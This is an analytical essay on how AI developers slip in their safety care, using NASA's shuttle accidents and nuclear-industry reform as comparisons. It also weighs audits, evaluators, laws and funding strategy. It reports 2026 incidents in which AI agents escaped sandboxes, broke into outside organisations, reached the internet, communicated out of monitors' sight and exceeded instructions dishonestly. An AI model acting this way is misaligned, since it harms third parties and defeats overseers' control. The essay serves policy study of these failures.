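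In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake and not wrongdoing. She chose the case because it looked like misconduct by managers who knew the danger and ignored it, but she found from the records that people had followed NASA's procedures closely. She explained the launch as a result of the "normalisation of deviance", in which an organisation gradually comes to accept something that its own standards had ruled out.

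The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, described how NASA engineers came to accept damage to the O-rings. The design did not allow for gas damaging the O-rings. When engineers first found such damage on a returned booster, they decided that the joint could tolerate it and approved the next flight. They then took further damage as evidence that the joint was behaving as expected. They widened the range of damage they considered safe whenever they saw a worse case, and the safe landings seemed to prove them right.

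The warning signs were also confusing at the time, because a damaged seal was often followed by flights with little or no damage, and engineers thought they had solved the problem. In January 1985, after a shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three unusually cold nights, gas got past the first O-ring and reached the second. Engineers realised that they needed data on the effects of cold, but the work had low priority because such weather seemed unlikely to return to Florida. A year later they had no test results to support their warning. NASA had also lowered the joint's official risk rating and closed the problem in its tracking system the month before the launch.

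Vaughan's *System Effects*, a later chapter on both shuttle accidents, explains why nobody stopped the drift. Under what she calls a culture of production, NASA would delay a flight for a clear danger but not for a thorough study of an ambiguous one. It also suffered from "structural secrecy". Senior officials knew that the O-rings were eroding, but they relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was. The engineers' judgment therefore passed up through NASA's formal pre-flight reviews without really being tested.

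Some of OpenAI's conduct before the July breach fits this account. Almost every shuttle flight produced anomalies, and tests in which agents attack software regularly produce harmless alarms, so in both settings one more alarm didn't look like a reason to stop. OpenAI's leaders, like NASA's, also depended on other people for information. But the comparison is far from exact, because NASA formally accepted the O-ring damage repeatedly over several years, whereas OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board.

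A greater danger in sorting minor incidents may be that staff get used to them. Staff who rate thousands of attempted escapes as minor may be right about every one and still come to see an attempted escape as ordinary.

If Vaughan is right, a developer's standards can slip even if its staff aren't reckless, and replacing those staff may not help. Their good intentions are also weak evidence that they will be careful later, because the people who launched Challenger had good intentions too.

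### What NASA's reforms left in place

On the shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Because of the damage, the shuttle broke apart during re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

Similarly, NASA's design had not allowed for foam strikes, but engineers had come to treat them as a maintenance problem. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10 per cent of the flights for which investigators had visible evidence. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower rating than earlier cases had received. They set a deadline for fixing it, then moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed".

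NASA had made serious changes after Challenger. It transferred the managers responsible or let them retire early, reviewed every critical part of the shuttle and began recording anomalies so that engineers could track them over time. Astronauts joined the final review before each launch. NASA also set up a safety office at its headquarters, but did not give it the direct authority that the Challenger commission had demanded. Safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

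Other improvements did not last. According to Vaughan, NASA's funding rose after the accident and then fell, and the agency again cut its safety staff and left more of the work to contractors. The International Space Station brought new deadlines. Successful flights made the cuts look harmless. One reform added to the problem. NASA had begun to label familiar anomalies "in-family" so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention, and foam strikes got less attention because they were familiar.

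Many people at NASA believed the agency had changed too much for the two accidents to have anything in common. After the Board published its findings, a woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again."

This history is evidence against the idea that high stakes will make an organisation careful, because everyone at NASA knew that every shuttle launch put lives at risk. But NASA did stop flying, sometimes for months, to repair faults that could plainly destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. High stakes made NASA careful about the dangers it recognised, but had little effect on how it treated those it had classed as minor. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Board thought the comparison could be made only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian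 roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal.

An AI developer could be careful in the same uneven way. It might hold back a model that had helped a tester design a weapon, but accept with little scrutiny behaviour that resembled hundreds of earlier cases in which nothing went wrong.

The shuttle evidence has limits. Investigators studied NASA because two flights ended in disaster, and Vaughan warns that hindsight hides the mistakes that the reforms after Challenger prevented. According to a footnote in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she also wrote most of the Board's chapter comparing the accidents, so the Board's findings don't independently confirm her theory. There is better evidence that the same weaknesses were present 17 years apart than there is for her explanation of why they lasted.

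### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry is a more hopeful case. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 didn't kill or injure anyone, but it frightened the companies that ran reactors. That December they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill. At the time, INPO inspected each of the 66 U.S. nuclear sites every two years. About 20 people spent two weeks at a site, and many of them worked at other companies' plants, so they knew what good work looked like. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and revealed every site's grade, from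 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a plant that got a 5 had to shut down.

Bad grades were expensive as well as embarrassing, because the industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged more to insure plants that did badly. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would have risked losing its insurance.

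INPO took years to gain this influence. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where they found staff asleep on the job. When the owner responded poorly, INPO sent letters and inspected again. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered the plant to close, and an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first reports.

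The industry's record improved enormously. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* (2009) gives these figures:

| Measure | 1985 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant safety events per plant | Almost 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns, all plants | Over 500 | About 50 |
| Workers' total radiation dose | (baseline) | Less than 20 per cent of the 1985 level |

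The gains also lasted. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022), the average number of significant events had stayed close to zero for more than 25 years.

It is unclear how much of this INPO achieved. The NRC credits regulation, including its own decision to station at least two inspectors at every site, and doesn't mention INPO. The oil spill commission thought that INPO appeared to have helped. The figures can't show which reform helped most, because they begin six years after the accident, when both INPO and the stricter rules already existed, and no comparable group of American plants went without them. They do show that an industry can become much safer after a scare.

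### Why some industries reform and others don't

Nuclear companies had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. They could not operate without the government's permission, and they believed that a bad accident at one plant could end the whole industry. American oil companies also needed permission to drill offshore, but they responded differently to their own accidents. Between 1996 and 2009, companies lost control of wells in the US part of the Gulf of Mexico 79 times. During those years, the industry's main association, the American Petroleum Institute, resisted a rule that would have required every company to have a complete safety management system. The association both lobbied for the industry and wrote its safety standards. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

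The same commission found that, from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both places. Weather, equipment and record-keeping may explain part of the gap, but a difference this large suggests that a company's level of care varies with where it operates. A company that cuts corners under one set of rules may behave much better under another.

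Self-policing has a poor record when no regulator enforces it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and declared it a failure.

The US Navy's submarine safety programme also suggests why some reforms last. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to non-combat causes. Within 54 days of the nuclear submarine Thresher sinking in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created the SUBSAFE programme. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group checks that everyone follows the rules.

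NASA lacked this separation, which suggests that a reform is more likely to last when the people who can stop the work don't answer to those who have to finish it on time. Three or four organisations are too few to establish a general rule, and these differed in many other ways. A submarine programme also has no rival about to launch the same product.

The AI industry resembles the nuclear industry in that only a few companies build the most capable models, and a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on them all. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists obstacles to copying INPO in the oil industry, including the large number of companies, the variety of technology and executives' fear of revealing trade secrets. The number of companies is a smaller obstacle in AI, but secrecy is at least as large a one, as OpenAI's cuts to the outside report on the July breach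 showed.

Another difference is that the nuclear industry had decades to improve, with reactors that changed slowly. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the breach, argues in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that relying on better security alone is a "losing battle". A company can strengthen its sandboxes, she says, but within six months its agents will be much more capable, and they will look for new holes if they still tend to cheat. She thinks developers need common rules, enforced fairly on all of them.

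### How developers responded in 2026

The incidents of 2026 gave AI companies an early chance to show whether they would reform. Announcements are weak evidence, because a careless company can promise to do better as easily as a careful one. Actions are stronger evidence when the company spends time or money on them, or takes them before a fault has harmed anyone.

| Action | Cost to the company | What prompted it |
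|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer | Training time, with its largest planned run on hold for longer | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic halted some evaluations and paused some training environments | Delays to testing and training | Its models had broken into three organisations |
| OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days from 20 September | Training time and internal use of its best models | A model in training had reached the internet |
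| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Its own tests found that the model exceeded its instructions and was not always honest |

The summer pauses came after outsiders had suffered break-ins, so a careless company might have paused too. If a careful developer would always pause after such a breach and a careless one would pause 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. An observer who started at even odds should then raise the probability that the developer is careful only to 0.56. Anthropic's pauses are slightly stronger evidence of care because the company stopped some work even after dropping its pledge to pause.

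The September escape is harder to interpret. It began with an ordinary configuration error less than four weeks after OpenAI had promised reforms, which reflects poorly on those reforms. But the company reacted much faster than it had in the summer, and it stopped its most advanced training even though it said it had contained the incident. Compared with how NASA treated faults before Challenger, this was a strong response to one that had done little harm.

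OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it cut off its research environments from the internet and then had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. This is a much harder test than checking that a list of repairs is complete.

In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the agents had discovered unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how the company had set up its own services. These let agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the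 underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before it restarted training. It also says it found no route to the internet that an agent could easily use while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out every route.

This exercise is good evidence of effort, since OpenAI looked for faults that might have delayed it further and then published what it found. It also raises the question of why the September error got through, because OpenAI's agents had already shown in July that they could find gaps of this kind. Unless the error was new, a similar exercise during the summer pause might have found it first.

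Outsiders could judge the repairs only after training had resumed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI took a real risk by letting outsiders search for faults and publish them, but until someone checks the fixes, the only evidence for them is OpenAI's own statement.

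The company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those messages could lead to complaints and lawsuits, so a company that cared only about its reputation would have been tempted to send fewer.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up a planned release over faults that its own tests had found and that had not yet reached the public. Suppose that a careful developer would do this 60 per cent of the time and a careless one 20 per cent (invented figures). The likelihood ratio is 3, which would raise the probability that the developer is careful from 0.50 to 0.75. The evidence is weaker if the attention that followed the July breach would have pushed a careless developer to cancel 40 per cent of the time, since the ratio then falls to 1.5 and the probability to 0.60. The decision also contrasts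 with OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update, though with Astra the company had test results and not just its testers' impressions.

These responses make it harder to argue that OpenAI will ignore a more dangerous problem as it ignored the alarms of May and June. They are much weaker evidence of how it would act with a close rival, no recent scandal and an ambiguous warning, roughly the conditions in which it ignored those alarms. NASA, too, was most careful in the first years after Challenger. Training models without internet access slows OpenAI's research every day, so the company will have a constant reason to relax the rule, and that reason will seem stronger after a year without an escape.

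## Changing strategy after a failure of care

OpenAI can restore internet access to its training whenever it decides that isolation is no longer worth the trouble. Someone with money, research time or political influence could try to make that reversal harder by paying for audits or campaigning for a law. They could instead support research into methods that would keep a model safe even if its developer is careless. Few people can do all of this at once, and the best use of their next dollar or month depends on both how hard alignment is and how careful developers are.

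### What each combination favours

| Combination | Gains priority | Loses priority |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, careful developers | Ordinary testing, and help for new companies | Slowing down, and research into new alignment methods |
| Easy problem, careless developers | Audits, compulsory tests, protection for staff who report problems | Research into new methods, because developers aren't using the old ones |
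| Hard problem, careful developers | Basic research, and time for it to succeed | Inspections, which would mostly confirm that the developer does what it claims |
| Hard problem, careless developers | Slowing down, outside control, and methods that need little care | Research that only a patient developer would apply |

In the invented figures used earlier, the risk of catastrophe when alignment is easy is 0.01 for a careful developer and 0.10 for a careless one. Ordinary care would therefore remove nine-tenths of the careless developer's risk. A new alignment technique would remove none of that, since the developer already has a technique that works and isn't using it. An inspector or a court can change what the developer does, so bad practice makes outside constraint more valuable even if alignment is easy.

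With a hard problem, the risk was 0.30 for the careful developer and 0.80 for the careless one. Making the careless developer careful would reduce its risk by 0.50. A discovery that made the problem easy would reduce it by 0.70, but only if the careless developer applied the discovery. If there is only an even chance of that, the expected reduction falls to 0.35, and better care again reduces the risk more. These figures leave out the chance that the effort to bring about either change fails completely, which can happen to a campaign for a law as well as to a research programme.

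### Minimum testing periods

In May 2024 OpenAI limited its tests of GPT-4o to one week because it had already chosen a launch date. A compulsory testing period would prevent developers from shortening tests to meet a launch date.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for a law with a rule of this kind. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a developer would wait 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability before using its new model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, so his rule restricts research inside the company, not sales to customers. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, during which it still uses models that it judges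 safe for work on safety and security.

A company could keep its testers away from the model for most of a waiting period, so a good rule would specify the tests as well as the number of days. A waiting period also wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke in during a test.

Neither California nor New York has set a minimum period by law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

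### Auditors and embedded evaluators

When a company is the only judge of its own checks, nobody else knows which ones it skipped. In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was for every leading developer to give a team of outsiders lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared these outsiders to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

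Anthropic took this step in October, when it gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the upper two tiers don't, and METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, also has employee-level access. Anthropic can remove information from METR's reports only if it falls into narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

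OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. This could seriously limit them after an incident, because the staff often know best who saw a warning and who dismissed it.

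Removing evidence can also leave readers with little to check. METR spent almost three months examining how fast Anthropic's models were improving, under an arrangement separate from the new one. It estimated in November that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement in full. His reason is good, but a company with something to hide could give the same one.

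A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, since big banks get whole teams of examiners. This is probably true of a full audit, but one outsider in the right place can catch some failures. An evaluator who read OpenAI's security alerts in June could have told its leaders about the agents' message board. The evaluator could not have stopped the tests, though, because these agreements don't appear to include that power.

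### Investigations and protection for staff

Embedded evaluators might notice a problem early, while investigators establish its cause afterwards. METR's proposal for independent investigations depends on companies agreeing to them, but in a lawsuit a court can order a company to hand over its messages. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI will contest such claims in its own interest, and a settlement could keep the evidence private.

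A funder could help prepare a better system by paying to train investigators or to develop a common format for agents' activity logs. Both would be useful whether a public agency or a nonprofit did the investigating.

The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring took their warning to the executives responsible for the schedule. Staff in that position need to be able to raise concerns with someone else. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. They asked for an end to agreements that forbid criticism about risks, according to The Hill.

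California's AI safety law, SB 53, now forbids developers from punishing staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks when those staff report serious dangers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports. This protection costs little and doesn't depend on a regulator knowing what to investigate. But it probably wouldn't cover a support worker who received a complaint like Gupta's about Bing, and it can't help with a problem that nobody inside the company has noticed.

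### Coordinated slowing

If a company is rushing because of its rivals, more inspectors will not remove the cause. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

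The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A 2025 statement introduced by the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

*Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim's reading of the employees' letter. Hashim separates competition among American companies from competition between the United States and China. If each American company would stop provided the others did, the government could solve the first problem with a law. The second requires a treaty that both countries want to sign and a way for each to check that the other is complying, such as detecting training runs above an agreed size.

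Amodei's second and third steps address these two problems. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult. Alexander mentions antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that companies should start setting voluntary standards while they wait for legislation. In the third, the United States would seek an agreement with China but keep restricting exports of advanced chips.

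Neither government welcomed the plan at first. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The two countries have since moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help in an emergency but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

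Slowing down is useful only if developers use the time to make models safer. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling agents. He considers current models a "gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. But a careless developer might spend the same year building a larger model to release when the pause ended.

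### Methods for careless hands

Technical research can also address carelessness. A careless developer is more likely to use a safeguard that takes little money or effort, is on by default and needs no expert to interpret it. With a shared set of questions that invite flattery, OpenAI could have tested its GPT-4o update with almost no extra work. A monitor that reads agents' reasoning could come with the software that runs them, and stay on unless a team deliberately switched it off.

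Volvo's emergency brakes had all these qualities, and Uber disabled them because their radar conflicted with Uber's. A designer therefore has to ensure that a safeguard works alongside experimental equipment. The 27 June alert exposed another weakness, because the alarm worked but OpenAI's staff let the test continue. A system that paused the test until a named person restarted it would have made that decision harder to take casually, but it would also have stopped many harmless tests.

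These methods are most useful if alignment is fairly easy. No one has found a simple, reliable way to train the background sycophancy out of chatbots, for example, so there is no fix yet that could be made easy for a careless company to adopt.

### Which rules bind

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. In the one-page, voluntary accord, the companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, which leaves each company free to choose its own.

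The accord now has deadlines, but nobody can fine a company for missing them. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that the companies "will aim to" have the board committees review compliance by 31 January as well.

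State and European laws do bind companies:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The state's suit against OpenAI may rest on older laws, so it isn't necessarily a first use of this one.
- New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, so the state has not yet been able to enforce it. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.
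- Illinois has an audit law, which turns into a legal duty what the accord leaves to a promise. Its value will depend on how much the auditors can see and publish.
- The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which people can use for many kinds of task. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to withdraw one and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It does not seem to have fined a leading developer so far.

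California's $1 million fine is small for these companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion, about 80,000 times as much, when it sold shares to the public in November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The European powers are a more serious threat to a company that wants European customers.

Amodei is asking for a federal law that would go further than the state laws. Besides the waiting period and embedded evaluators, it would require outside tests, as well as risk assessments before training and internal use. Authorities could block a model's training or release if its safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. The law would set a minimum and leave states mostly free to be stricter.

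### Whether one company's restraint matters

Alexander guesses that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10 per cent, and even that assumes the company could keep its staff and computing power out of use. He thinks it more likely that researchers would join rivals, investors would leave and cloud providers would find other customers. The leading project could end up with more talent, while the company that cared most about safety would lose its influence over policy. Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" share the basic worry, acknowledging that no single company can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

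This is a strong argument against leaving the race in order to slow it, but a weaker one against a company fixing its own practices. If OpenAI stops running agents without monitors, fewer of its agents will break into other people's servers, whatever its rivals do. Most of the checks that developers skipped in the cases so far would have delayed them by days or weeks without losing them their place in the industry.

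Amodei also argues that when one company sets a good example, others follow it, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. OpenAI's pledge on embedded evaluators is some evidence for this, since Altman made it in response to Anthropic's. The terms that followed were weaker, which suggests that a rival can copy an announcement more easily than a practice. OpenAI linked its agreements to the White House accord, so political pressure may have mattered as much as Anthropic's example.

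In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz adds that leading gives Anthropic more influence but also pushes its rivals to build faster. He thinks this is a bad trade if Anthropic's own standards are too low. Less than two months after Amodei called for slower progress, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which gives this objection some weight.

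At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He called the six-week delay substantial because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. It is too soon to know whether anyone will follow. Alexander would prefer companies to use their influence in other ways, such as publicly promising to slow down if all their competitors do, lobbying for an agreement, and developing technology to verify one.

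### Whether rules become paperwork

Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that any specification would stop a determined company from gaming them. As evidence he cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. He thinks this shows that the company will write one version for the law and another "for real". Having two documents does show how easily a legal duty can become separate from the work it was supposed to govern, though it doesn't prove that either document is false.

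Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring things an outsider can check. An auditor can determine from computer logs whether a monitor was running on 27 June, but would struggle to judge whether a company adequately "considered" a risk. Published promises also have some legal force, because California prohibits developers from making seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Liability gives companies a reason to do more than complete the paperwork that safety rules require. Amodei wants companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and the damages from a catastrophe might be far more than any company could pay.

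### The cost to technical research

If alignment is technically hard, a funder that moves money from alignment research to audits may be cutting work that is badly needed. Researchers who lose a grant take other jobs, and a new team may need years to reach the same point. A law that makes companies use known methods would, in that case, enforce methods that don't work well enough.

The objection is right about the damage, and this justifies a minimum research budget that developers don't cut after any incident. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore carelessness, because research reduces risk only when developers use it. OpenAI already had programs that could monitor its agents' reasoning but had not switched them on, and more research on monitoring would not have changed that. Audits can also help research directly. METR's evaluators may learn how training produces bad behaviour, which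 outside researchers rarely get to see.

### A rule fixed in advance

A funder can limit the influence of alarm and wishful thinking by deciding before the next incident how to respond to it. Suppose that a foundation spends $10 million a year, with $7 million for alignment research and $3 million for outside constraint. Its trustees adopt this rule:

- **Trigger:** a leading developer's system harms outsiders or escapes from a test, and someone alleges a skipped check or an overruled warning.
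- **Evidence standard:** a document from the time, or an admission that damages the company, supports the allegation. A reviewer with no stake in either budget must be at least 80 per cent confident that the developer was careless and that proper care would have prevented the incident.
- **Action:** the foundation moves $1 million a year, for two years, from uncommitted research money to the option that addresses the lapse. Research never falls below $5 million.
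- **Reversal:** the money returns early if outsiders confirm the repair and the developer then goes 12 months without another qualifying lapse. It also returns if a reviewer is 80 per cent confident that a serious failure happened in spite of careful practice.

The invented risk figures can help set the standard. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If the developer is careless, making it careful saves 0.09 on an easy problem and 0.50 on a hard one, an average of 0.295. A research breakthrough saves an average of 0.175 if the developer has an even chance of using it. Constraint is therefore worth 0.12 more. If the developer is already careful, constraint saves nothing and a breakthrough saves an average of 0.145. Assuming that a dollar is equally likely to succeed in either use, the foundation should move money when

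*p* × 0.12 > (1 − *p*) × 0.145

where *p* is the probability that the developer is careless. This holds once *p* exceeds about 0.55. The trustees choose 0.80 because a research team is harder to rebuild than an auditing budget. If a careless developer were certain to use a breakthrough, research would be worth 0.35, and the foundation should not move the money at all. The trustees should therefore find out how often companies adopt the research they pay for.

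The Hugging Face breach passes the test because OpenAI's own report documents that the alert of 27 June was overruled. The $1 million would go to independent investigation and to evaluators who can see security alerts. The September 2026 escape meets the trigger if someone alleges a skipped check, but it does not meet the evidence standard, because no public document shows that OpenAI ignored a warning or a known test for that configuration error. Persistent sycophancy comes closest to meeting the last condition for reversal. A reviewer who was confident that companies had carefully tried to remove it would return the money to research.

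The trustees can use the accord's dates as an early check. If OpenAI has no outside auditor by 31 December, the trustees have no reason to expect the confirmed repair that would lead to the money's early return. A campaigner could use the same rule to choose which bill to support, and a researcher could apply it to months of work instead of dollars.

The rule names a reviewer because people can dispute whether a vague trigger has been met. Anthropic's scaling policy, for instance, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. After METR's November report, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Without an agreed reviewer, the company decides whether it has crossed the threshold and when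 to tell anyone.

Exceptions can cause the same trouble. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a developer commit to advancing no faster than it can safely manage, unless that would leave it behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The exception is sensible, but companies tend to think well of their own caution, so someone else should decide whether a rival is less cautious.

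### Reading incidents to fit a strategy

A rule like this fails if the people applying it have already decided what to fund. A campaigner who wants stricter laws, for example, can conclude from a careless developer's incident that companies can't be trusted without laws, and from a careful developer's incident that even the best company needs them. A research director can likewise argue after a careless developer's incident that only better technology will survive human error, and after a careful developer's that the problem is hard. Both could be right about what to fund, but neither is learning it from the incidents.

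These errors compound quickly. Suppose five incidents have likelihood ratios of 2, 2, 1, ½ and ½ for the claim that developers are careless. The ratios multiply to 1, so someone who began at even odds should stay there. A campaigner who gives every incident a ratio of 2 would instead reach odds of 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97 per cent, from the same evidence.

The amount of damage is also easy to interpret selectively. Alexander objects to taking comfort from how little harm the Hugging Face breach did, and compares the breach to the light rain at the edge of a hurricane. The comparison is fair if there are separate reasons to expect worse, and he points to the steady improvement of AI systems. But someone who treats every harmless incident this way can never be reassured by one. Amodei set a better standard in an earlier essay quoted by Lawfare, writing that an honest search for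 danger "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

Before an investigation reports, the trustees can write down what they would fund if it found carelessness and what they would fund if it found careful work. If they would make the same grant either way, they should argue for it without citing the incident.
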